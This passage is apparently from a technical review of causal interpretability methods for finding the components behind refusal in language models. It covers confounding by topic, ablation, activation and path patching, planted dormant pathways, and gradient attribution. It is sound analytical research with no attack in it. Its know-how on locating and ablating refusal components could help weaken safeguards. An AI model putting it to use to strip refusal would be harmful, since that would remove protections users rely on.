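$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid H=0] = a_i + t_i d$$

The indirect effect of harm requires a different comparison. Take one harmless prompt with topic $T$, where the component's activation is $t_i T$. If the same prompt were harmful, its activation would be $a_i + t_i T$. Supplying this value while leaving everything else alone changes the refusal margin by

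$$b_i(a_i + t_i T) - b_i t_i T = a_i b_i$$

The topic cancels because it is the same on both sides. The total effect of harm is $c + \sum_j a_j b_j$, and the direct effect with respect to component $i$ is that total minus $a_i b_i$.

In a linear model, the indirect effect is the product $a_i b_i$, the cause's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome. This is a standard result in statistics (MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz, 2007, *Mediation Analysis*). An activation difference estimates only $a_i$, and that estimate is accurate only when topic does not confound it.

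Psychologists sometimes measure the two factors in separate experiments. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a 1974 study in which white participants interviewed Black or white applicants, and gave the Black applicants shorter and less friendly interviews. In a second experiment, interviewers working with the researchers used one of these two styles with each participant, and participants who got the shorter, less friendly interviews performed worse. The first experiment showed that the applicant's race affected the interview, and the second showed that the interview affected performance. A researcher who finds a difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts has done only the equivalent of the first experiment.

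The table gives an example with $d = 0.8$ and $c = 0.5$.

| Component | Response to harm $a$ | Response to topic $t$ | Downstream influence $b$ | Activation difference $a + td$ | Indirect effect $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic reader | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Unused harm detector | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary carrier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-activity trigger | 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |

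The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The two components with the largest activation differences have no indirect effect. The other two account for 3 of the 3.5 units of total effect, and the remaining 0.5 bypasses all four components.

The topic reader ranks first because of confounding. It responds to a topic, not to harm, but harmful prompts contain more of that topic. Harm accounts for 3.5 of the 3.9 difference in refusal margin between the two sets of prompts. The other 0.4 comes from the topic, through the topic reader's slight influence on refusal.

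The harm detector ranks second because it responds only to harm, but later layers don't use its output. A linear probe on that output would classify prompts perfectly. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for an image classifier, whose "has red plumage" concept could activate on every picture of a cardinal while the prediction depends on "has crest". Controlling for topic would not expose this error, because the detector responds to harm itself, not to topic.

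The trigger ranks last because components differ in their downstream influence. Harm raises its activation by only 0.4, but each unit of activation adds 5 to the refusal margin. A researcher who kept only components above an activity threshold would probably discard the trigger, which is the most important component.

Activation differences also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If a developer multiplied a component's activation by 10 and divided its downstream influence by 10, the model's outputs and the indirect effect would stay the same, but the activation difference would be 10 times larger. Standardizing the differences removes this problem, but the result still contains no information about $b_i$.

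The rankings do agree under certain conditions. Let $s_i = a_i/\Delta_i$, the part of the activation difference that comes from harm, for components where $\Delta_i$ is not zero. Then

$$|a_i b_i| = |\Delta_i| \times |s_i b_i|$$

If $|s_i b_i|$ is the same nonzero number for every component, ranking components by the size of their activation difference gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their indirect effect. In the simplest case, harmful and harmless prompts have the same topics, so $d = 0$ and every $s_i$ is 1, and later layers respond equally to every component.

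Somewhat unequal influence does no damage. If component $i$ has a larger activation difference than component $j$ and both have some indirect effect, they keep their order as long as

$$\frac{|s_j b_j|}{|s_i b_i|} < \frac{|\Delta_i|}{|\Delta_j|}$$

The ordinary carrier's activation difference is 2.5 times the trigger's. The trigger still ranks higher because its downstream influence is 5, but it would have stayed behind the carrier if that influence were below 2.5. A ranking by activation difference is therefore more reliable when the gaps are large. How large they must be depends on how much influence varies between components, which researchers usually don't know before they intervene.

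### Effects that cancel

Effects that pass along different paths can have opposite signs, which statisticians call inconsistent mediation. MacKinnon and colleagues give the hypothetical example of workers who make widgets. More intelligent workers tend to make more widgets, but they also get bored more easily, and bored workers make fewer. The two effects could cancel completely, making intelligence and output appear unrelated. Pearl discusses a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also reduces the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis.

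Near-perfect cancellation can occur in real data. *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness* (2026) reports two indirect associations between awareness of AI disruption and competence in design innovation. The association through a motivation to seek gains was 0.0929, and the association through a motivation to avoid losses was −0.0884. Each was clearly different from zero, but their sum, 0.0045, was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

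A model could likewise contain a component that responds to harm by making refusal less likely. Suppose the example had a fifth component with $a = 1$ and $b = -2$. Its indirect effect of −2 would cancel the trigger's, and the total effect of harm would fall from 3.5 to 1.5. A researcher looking only at the total might conclude that the model had little machinery for refusal. Percentages would also be confusing, because the trigger alone would account for 133% of the total effect. Reporting each effect with its sign is clearer.

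Vig and colleagues found opposing effects in GPT-2, where many heads reduced the overall gender effect. They also found that 10 heads matched all 144. The other 134 made almost no difference as a group, but some of them may have had sizable effects that canceled. Effects can also cancel between prompts. The researchers removed sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one. The average total effect for GPT-2 small on the main set of pronoun sentences was 0.249 with this filter and 0.115 without it.

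Even a single component can have effects that cancel. It might raise the refusal margin by 4 units through one later head and lower it by 4 through another. Its overall influence $b_i$ is then zero, so intervening on the whole component gives the same result as intervening on the unused harm detector. Intervening would distinguish the two only if something disabled one of the later heads. To handle such cases, Pearl defined path-specific effects, in which a change in the cause passes along selected connections while all others carry their reference values. Path patching applies this idea to networks.

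Correlational scores can miss a component for a similar reason. Suppose harm activates a component ($a = 2$), the sensitive topic suppresses it ($t = -2.5$), and $b = 1$. With $d = 0.8$, its activation difference is $2 - 2.5 \times 0.8 = 0$, but its indirect effect is 2, as large as the trigger's. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would not help, because the true average difference is zero.

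### Adjusting for topic in Bloomz and Phi-3-mini

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to remove the influence of topic when studying toxic language. They wanted to test whether only a few units in a model are responsible for harmful output. They argued that a topic such as politics attracts toxic language, so a method that ignores topic may select units that respond to politics in general.

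The researchers gave prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, to two small models, Bloomz and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. GPT-4 labeled 7.5% of Bloomz's continuations and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. To define topics, they converted each prompt to a vector with a separate language model and sorted the vectors into three clusters. The toxicity rates in the clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini.

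For each MLP block, they estimated the indirect effect of changing from a prompt $q$ to another prompt $q'$:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mu(q, q') - \mu(q, q)$$

Here $\mu(q, q')$ is the expected toxicity when the model receives prompt $q$ but the block has the activations it would have on $q'$. One could measure this by replacing the activations and rerunning the model. Fotouhi and colleagues instead estimated it from ordinary runs, using a weighting method that economists developed for data where experiments are impossible. The method weights the prompts so that their vectors no longer correlate with topic. It then uses the relation between prompts and recorded activations to estimate the toxicity if the activations had come from a different prompt.

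The researchers plotted the estimated effect of each MLP block with and without adjusting for topic. The adjusted curves were flatter, especially for Bloomz, so the researchers concluded that toxicity was less localized than it had seemed. They did not report slopes, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

Topic adjustment does not always flatten the curve. In the four-component example, the activation differences are 4, 3, 1 and 0.4, and the topic reader accounts for 48% of their sum. Removing the topic term reduces the first difference to 0, and the harm detector then accounts for 68% of the sum, which makes the response to harm look more concentrated. If the estimates are right, the flatter curves therefore reflect a property of these two models.

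The estimates may be unreliable. The weighting method requires positivity, meaning that any prompt could in principle occur with any combination of topic and activations. In a language model, the prompt determines the activations, so a given set of activations will usually occur with only one prompt. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reduced it by compressing the prompt vectors and the activations to 25 dimensions each, which makes different prompts look more alike. But a block's original activations have 1,536 dimensions in Bloomz and 3,072 in Phi-3-mini, and the compression may discard the part that matters for toxicity.

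Topic has the same problem, since the clustering assigns every prompt to exactly one topic. Three clusters are also a coarse measure of topic. Their toxicity rates differ by at most 2.1 percentage points in Bloomz and 1.1 in Phi-3-mini, and a cluster could still contain many different subjects. Adjusting for cluster would not remove any confounding within a cluster.

Ablation would have been the most useful check, but Fotouhi and colleagues left it to future work. If the adjusted scores are better, removing the blocks or neurons they rank highest should reduce toxicity more than removing those the unadjusted scores rank highest. The paper makes a good case that topic can distort attribution, but it is weak evidence about where toxicity is in either model.

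### Why patching needs matched prompts

It may seem that an intervention would solve the problem of topic, since the researcher sets the activation directly. This is only partly true. In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from another prompt, and it carries everything that differs between the two prompts. Suppose a researcher takes a component's activation from a harmless prompt and inserts it into a run on a harmful one. In the linear model, the refusal margin falls on average by

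$$b_i(a_i + t_i d)$$

Unlike the activation difference, the patching effect includes downstream influence, but it still contains the topic term $t_i d$. The table compares the two scores for prompts that differ in topic and for matched prompts, where $d = 0$.

| Component | Activation difference, topics differ | Activation difference, topics matched | Patching effect, topics differ | Patching effect, topics matched |
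|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic reader | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Unused harm detector | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary carrier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-activity trigger | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

Only patching between matched prompts gives the correct indirect effect for all four components. Matching alone removes the topic reader but still ranks the unused detector first. Patching alone ranks the trigger first but assigns the topic reader an effect of 0.4 units. That error is small only because the topic reader has little downstream influence. If its $b$ were 1, its patching effect with unmatched prompts would be 4, the largest of all, even though the indirect effect of harm through it would still be zero.

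Replacing the topic reader's activation lowers the refusal margin, and a developer who wants to know whether a deletion would weaken refusal should take that into account. But this patching effect doesn't show that the component transmits information about harm. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish a model that refuses because it represents toxicity from one that refuses because of superficial correlates, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. They expect the first to behave more safely on new inputs. A model that relied on its topic reader would tend to refuse harmless chemistry questions and to answer harmful requests about unfamiliar subjects.

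Other replacement values raise the same issue. Mueller and colleagues use the term "indirect effect" for interventions that replace a component's value with its value on another prompt, its average over many prompts, or zero. Setting a component to zero in the linear model removes $b_i(a_i H + t_i T)$, including all of its response to topic. This can be a good test of whether refusal depends on the component, but it does not isolate the effect of harm.

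Matched prompts keep the topic and format the same and change only whether the request is harmful. An example is a question about storing bleach safely around children paired with one about using bleach to hurt someone. The one-word edits in the GPT-2 study follow the same principle, since "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" have the same structure and length. Equal length makes patching easier because each token has a counterpart at the same position in the other prompt.

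Matching cannot hold everything constant because the prompts must differ in some words. If every harmful version contains "hurt", a component that responds to that word will seem to respond to harm. Researchers can reduce this risk by expressing harmful intent in several ways and checking whether the same components have large effects each time. They can also include harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

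Some requests have no close harmless match. For example, almost any detailed question about producing a nerve agent is dangerous, so there may be no harmless prompt with the same topic and level of detail. This is another failure of positivity, and neither matching nor statistical weighting can supply the missing comparison. Results from matched prompts therefore apply most clearly to subjects that people ask about for both good and bad reasons. When the topic itself makes an answer dangerous, researchers may be unable to separate a component's response to harm from its response to topic.

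## Ablation, activation patching and path patching

After choosing which prompts to compare, a researcher must still decide what value to give the component and how much of the rest of the model may react to the change. Ablation, activation patching and path patching all fix an activation at a chosen value, but they take that value from different places. Two experiments on the same component can therefore give different results even if both are done correctly.

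### Ablation and the replacement value

An ablation experiment has four steps:

1. Clean run: run the model on a harmful prompt and record the refusal margin.
2. Contrast run: compute a replacement value from runs on other prompts. Zero ablation skips this step.
3. Replaced activation: run the harmful prompt again with the component's output set to the replacement value, and let all later layers recompute.
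4. Measured change: subtract the new refusal margin from the clean one, and average over many prompts.

The result depends heavily on the replacement value. Suppose a component's activation is 10 on harmless prompts and 11 on harmful ones, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the refusal margin.

| Replacement value | Drop in refusal margin on a harmful prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11 |
| Average over harmful prompts | 0 |
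| Average over an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts | 0.5 |
| Value from a random prompt in that mix (resampling) | 0 or 1, averaging 0.5 |
| Value from a matched harmless prompt | 1 |

Zero ablation removes 11 units, but only 1 of them signals harm. The other 10 are a constant that the component adds on every prompt. Replacing the component's output with its average over harmful prompts removes too little, because that average still contains the signal that the request is harmful.

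Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had to deal with both problems in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and "John gave a drink to" someone. The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output. The researchers instead replaced a component's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name appears twice, which the model uses to find the answer.

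Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement value deletes information but may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false value may resemble a different prompt, or it may conflict with the other activations and give later layers a combination they never received in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least:

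$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. The constant $a^*$, like zero or an average, contains no information about the particular prompt. If another constant does more damage than $a^*$, the excess must come from spoofing.

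The excess damage was large on the IOI task. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as a resampled value. The choice of replacement value also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking they got by using values from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the optimal constant.

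Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 did significantly less damage than setting them to their average, so zero is not always the most damaging replacement value.

The best replacement value seems to depend on the question. Pruning a component sets its output to zero, so zero ablation directly predicts the effect of pruning. To learn whether a component carries information about harm, it is better to use its output on a matched harmless prompt. If there is no close match, its average output over a mix of prompts or an optimal constant is a reasonable substitute.

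### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching takes the replacement from one chosen prompt. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, a basic experiment needs two prompts and three runs. A test of necessity starts with a refusal and tries to remove it:

1. Clean run: run the harmful prompt and record the refusal margin.
2. Contrast run: run the matched harmless prompt and save the component's activation.
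3. Replaced activation: run the harmful prompt again with the saved activation in place of the component's own.
4. Measured change: record how far the refusal margin falls.

A test of sufficiency starts with a compliant answer and tries to turn it into a refusal:

1. Clean run: run the harmless prompt and record the refusal margin.
2. Contrast run: run the matched harmful prompt and save the component's activation.
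3. Replaced activation: run the harmless prompt again with the saved activation in place of the component's own.
4. Measured change: record how far the refusal margin rises.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the necessity test noising and the sufficiency test denoising, and warn that the two can find different components. In their hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the contrast prompts contain random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the head's output has no effect without "Peace".

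The neuron passes the sufficiency test because its saved activation already reflects all the earlier steps. Late components are more likely to pass such tests for this reason. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream after the last layer always reproduces the other prompt's next-token prediction. That would make the model start to refuse, but it would not show which earlier components led to the refusal.

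Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how often the two tests disagree. Let $m_{11}$ be the refusal margin on the harmful prompt and $m_{00}$ the margin on the harmless one. Let $m_{10}$ be the margin on the harmful prompt with the component's harmless activation, and $m_{01}$ the reverse. Then

$$\text{necessity} = m_{11} - m_{10}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m_{01} - m_{00}$$

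$$\text{necessity} - \text{sufficiency} = m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00}$$

The difference is an interaction effect. It measures how much the component's influence depends on whether the rest of the model is also processing the harmful prompt. It is zero in a linear model.

In real models, the difference between necessity and sufficiency can be large enough to change how the components rank. For a task in which the two prompts differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, the rank correlation between necessity and sufficiency across the heads of GPT-2 small was 0.996. For IOI with three unrelated names as the contrast, it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The lowest value, 0.10, came from GPT-2 XL on a task that requires comparing two numbers.

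The IOI heads show how sufficiency and necessity rankings can differ. One head that copies the correct name to the output had the highest sufficiency of all 144, at 2.575 units of logit difference, but ranked 12th by necessity, at 0.294. Nine other heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by necessity, but between 19th and 139th by sufficiency. Their sufficiency can be low because a signal about a repeated name has little effect in a sentence where no name repeats.

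Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that the interaction is small when the component and the rest of the model change little between the two prompts. This is another reason to match prompts closely, but close matching makes the two tests agree partly by leaving fewer mechanisms to find. When the contrast only swapped the two names, the rank correlation rose to 0.919, but the necessity ranking left out all four induction heads, which here help to detect repetition. One of those heads ranked second with the three-name contrast.

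### Prompts and outcome measures

A patching result concerns only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt finds components that process the language. For refusal, patching between two harmful requests on different subjects would find components that respond to topic and could miss every component that responds to harm. Like correlational scores, patching misses any component whose output is the same on both prompts.

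The outcome measure also affects which components look important. Components' contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. Adding 2 to the logit of a refusing first word might raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% on one prompt and from 30% to 76% on another, so a component that contributes equally to both can look minor on the first and decisive on the second. Refusal rates make this problem worse, because they change only when a reply crosses the threshold between compliance and refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences when searching for components and consider measures such as accuracy better suited to confirming a result.

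Logit differences can also mislead. In a sufficiency test, the unpatched model strongly prefers a complying first word. A patch that only damages the model will tend to make all words more equally likely, which raises the refusal margin without bringing the model closer to refusing. Checking the two logits separately would help, since a real move toward refusal should raise the refusing word's logit, not just lower the complying word's. Generating some replies is a further check.

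### Direct logit attribution and components in series

Direct logit attribution is a popular shortcut that requires no intervention. Because the final residual stream is a sum, a researcher can take the vector $o_i$ that component $i$ added and calculate how much it contributes to the refusal margin:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_i = o_i \cdot \left(u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{comply}}\right)$$

The vectors $u_{\text{refuse}}$ and $u_{\text{comply}}$ are the rows of the model's output matrix for a word that begins a refusal and a word that begins a compliant response. Most models rescale the residual stream just before applying this matrix, so the calculation usually holds the scale at its observed value.

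This measures the component's own direct effect on the output, the part that no later component transmits. (In mediation analysis, "direct effect" instead means the part of the prompt's effect that bypasses the component.) *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the same kind of effect with an intervention that swaps the component's output between runs only at the end of the residual stream, after all other components have finished. Subtracting the result from the effect of ordinary patching gives the part that passes through later layers.

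That second part can be nearly everything. Suppose harm raises the activation of a trigger, G, by 0.5. A later component, A, amplifies it, and the refusal margin Y depends on both:

$$A = 4G, \qquad Y = 0.05\,G + A$$

G's direct contribution is $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. Its contribution through A is $4 \times 0.5 = 2.0$, so the total effect is 2.025.

| Measurement | G | A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0.025 (1.2% of the total) | 2.0 (98.8%) |
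| Patching the whole component | 2.025 (100%) | 2.0 (98.8%) |

Direct logit attribution gives A a score 80 times larger than G's, even though there would be no effect without G. The scores correctly measure direct effects, but a researcher who used them to decide which components to protect would probably overlook G.

Patching has a different drawback, which is that it can count the same effect twice. The two patching effects add up to 4.025, almost twice the total, because both include the 2.0 that passes from G through A. A researcher therefore can't add them to find out how much of the refusal behavior a group of components explains.

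### Path patching

Patching G shows that it matters but not how its influence reaches the output. Path patching answers this by changing one connection at a time. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads, with a sender whose output changes and a receiver that responds. Applied to refusal, their procedure has five steps:

1. Clean run: run the harmful prompt and save every activation.
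2. Contrast run: run the matched harmless prompt and save the sender's activation.
3. Restricted run: run the harmful prompt again with the sender set to its harmless value and every other attention head held at its value from the clean run. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Replaced activation: run the harmful prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute.
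5. Measured change: compare the refusal margin with that of the clean run.

Ordinary patching lacks the third step, which holds the other heads fixed so that the sender can't influence the receiver through them. In the series example, path patching from G to A lowers the refusal margin by 2.0, and path patching from G straight to the output lowers it by 0.025. Wang and colleagues let MLPs recompute in this step, so a path they call direct may still pass through an MLP. Their direct effects can therefore differ from those computed by direct logit attribution.

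Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that only path patching can distinguish. In one, a component affects the output entirely through a second component. In the other, it affects the output directly, while the second component receives the same signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching whole components can give identical results for both. Path patching can also detect a component whose effects along different paths cancel.

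GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other, so testing them all would be slow. Wang and colleagues instead worked backward from the output. They first found three heads that copy the correct name and have a large positive direct effect on the output. They then looked for heads that influence where those three attend and found four in earlier layers. None of the four had stood out for its direct effect, so they are a real example of components like G.

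After finding a connection, researchers still need to test what information it transmits. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the four heads' outputs with their outputs on specially constructed sentences. Normally the model favored the correct name by a logit difference of 3.55. With outputs from a sentence that had different names in the same positions, the difference fell to 2.45. With outputs from a sentence that reversed the positions, it fell to −0.99, meaning the model favored the wrong name. The heads mainly transmit where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser extent which name it was. Researchers could use similar sets of prompts to test whether a head that affects refusal transmits information about harmful intent or only about particular words.

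Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Writing out the whole computation and giving each appearance of the input its own label produces

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each label corresponds to one path. To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$, a researcher sets $x_3$ to the contrast prompt and the other three to the original. If the claim is correct, the output stays the same.

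They used this to test a well-known account of how induction heads continue repeated text, for example by predicting "athan" after "N" if "Nathan" appeared earlier. In a small model with two layers of attention, the paths in the simplest version of the account explained only 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths through other heads in the first layer raised this to 48.6%. An explanation can therefore identify real connections and still leave more than half of the effect unexplained. *APP* (2025) warns that automated searches can also miss components that work against the behavior. For refusal, those would be the components that make the model more willing to comply.

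### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can work for the wrong reason if it puts the model in a state that no real prompt would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods push activations outside their natural distribution, and noted that some experiments multiply them by as much as 15. Even an activation copied from a real prompt can be unnatural in combination with the activations around it. The divergence may be harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, but it may also switch on a pathway that is normally inactive.

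The risk is greatest in subspace patching, where researchers patch one direction within a component's output. Suppose the output has two coordinates. The first is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every real prompt, but raising it would make the model refuse. Neither coordinate transmits information about harm to the model's response.

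Suppose a researcher patches only the diagonal direction between them, from a harmful prompt with output (1, 0) into a harmless one with output (0, 0). The diagonal part of (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), so the patched output becomes (0.5, 0.5). This raises the second coordinate, so the model refuses. Patching the entire output would insert (1, 0) and leave the model's behavior unchanged. If patching a direction has an effect but patching the whole component does not, the researcher should suspect this kind of error.

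In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) recount the dispute over how much this matters. Makelov and colleagues constructed a case in which subspace patching succeeded through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are in practice. The question is hard to settle because nobody knows the true mechanism in an ordinary model.

Liu and Chen planted dormant pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. They focused particularly on distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it gives the desired output. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of this method's successes came mainly from planted pathways when those pathways produced unusual activity in individual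 neurons. The training rewards any direction that gives the desired output, including an unnatural one.

One possible safeguard is to check how far a patched activation is from normal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags activations more than two units from the usual distribution on a standard measure of distance. If the patch also has a sizable effect, the library labels it as probably spurious. Liu and Chen's results suggest such labels are unreliable. On their scale for detection methods, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the same type of distance scored 0.82 in one setting and 0.32 in another. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored below chance on the pronoun task (0.21 to 0.46), so the interventions that used a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others.

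They had more success checking later layers. Their method restricts each later neuron's activity to its range on real prompts with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway produced unusual activity in individual neurons. When each neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models.

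In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to be genuine from the search. These results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary patching, though the check cannot rule out unusual combinations of neuron activity. Studies that train a direction to produce refusal, or add one at high strength, deserve more caution.

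### Benchmarks and controls

A ranking of components can be tested by keeping only the highest-ranked ones, ablating the rest and seeing how much of the behavior survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark on this idea. It evaluates circuits, each defined by its connections as well as its components. For a circuit $C$ and a full model $N$, the measure is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

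Here $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. An $f$ of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model. The researchers compute $f$ for circuits of many sizes and report the average distance from 1, so lower scores are better. The table shows the three settings in which it was feasible to patch every connection exactly.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
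|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Similarity between outputs and inputs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient approximation of patching | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The second method, which involves no intervention, treats a connection as important if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. It was better than random in eight of the 11 combinations of model and task and worse in three, while the gradient method in the last row beat it in all 11. This supports interventional scores over correlational ones, although the comparison somewhat favors interventional scores because the benchmark uses interventions to grade the results.

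Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than an approximation of it in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They also note that it tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small, where ablating all 144 heads reduced performance on IOI less than ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit. The other heads helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it toward the wrong name when the circuit was ablated. Entries to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition based on MIB, improved their results by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

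MIB's tasks cover names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, where the model's first word is either right or wrong. None of them involves refusal, and a method that does well on them may do worse on a behavior that extends over a whole reply and has no single correct wording.

Even a circuit that passes a necessity test may not be specific to the behavior. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) found circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's circuit usually did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type. But under one method of scoring components, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits; under a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits mostly contained the same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for almost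 everything. The main conclusions held with both zero and mean ablation. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

A study that reports a loss of refusal after ablating a set of components should also ablate random sets of the same size and measure how well the model still performs other tasks. If the ablated model can no longer answer ordinary questions, the components may have little to do with safety in particular.

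## Gradient attribution as an estimate of intervention

Patching every component separately is impractical in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion patchable neuron activations in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Gradient attribution uses derivatives to estimate the effects of all these patches at once, instead of rerunning the model for each one.

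### The first-order formula

Hold the prompt fixed, and let $F(a)$ be the refusal margin when a component has activation $a$ and all later layers recompute. Patching in a baseline value $a_0$, such as the component's activation on a matched harmless prompt, changes the margin by $F(a_0) - F(a)$. A Taylor expansion writes this change as

$$F(a_0) - F(a) = F'(a)\,(a_0 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}F''(a)\,(a_0 - a)^2 + \dots$$

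Gradient attribution keeps only the first term:

$$F(a_0) - F(a) \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,(a_0 - a)$$

Gradient attribution assumes that the slope is constant from $a$ to $a_0$. A head's output is a vector, so the researcher multiplies the slope by the change in each coordinate and adds up the products.

Two forward passes give $a$ and $a_0$ for every component. One backward pass, which developers also use to find gradients during training, gives every slope. Nanda, who introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*, estimated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The formula applies to neurons, latents and router outputs as well as heads.

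In the linear model of harm and topic, the slope for component $i$ is its downstream influence $b_i$, which an activation difference leaves out. The formula gives exactly the patching effect in this model. Gradient attribution is more than a correlation because the slope reflects how the rest of the network would respond to a change in the component.

Gradient attribution is still weaker evidence than a measured intervention, because it estimates the effect of a change that nobody has made. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the activation, but the baseline may be far from the current value, so the estimate can be inaccurate. The method also has the limitations of the patch it approximates, including the need for matched prompts.

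### Where the straight line fails

Suppose a component affects the refusal margin through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends:

$$F(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

On a harmful prompt the activation is 8, where the curve is nearly flat. Changing it to −8 lowers $F$ from almost 1 to almost 0, but the slope at 8 is only 0.000335, so the formula predicts a change of about −0.005. For a component that starts on the steep part of the curve, the formula overestimates the effect.

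| Change in activation | True change in $F$ | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From 8 to −8 | −0.999 | −0.005 |
| From 0 to −8 | −0.500 | −2.000 |

The formula misses almost the entire effect in the first row and overstates it fourfold in the second. Ranking the changes by these estimates would put the less important one first.

Attention can saturate in the same way. When a head places nearly all its weight on one token, slightly changing the vectors that determine its attention makes almost no difference, although replacing them could redirect the head completely. Kramár and colleagues found that this gave many important components of Pythia-12B low scores. They address this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the straight-line approximation only for later steps.

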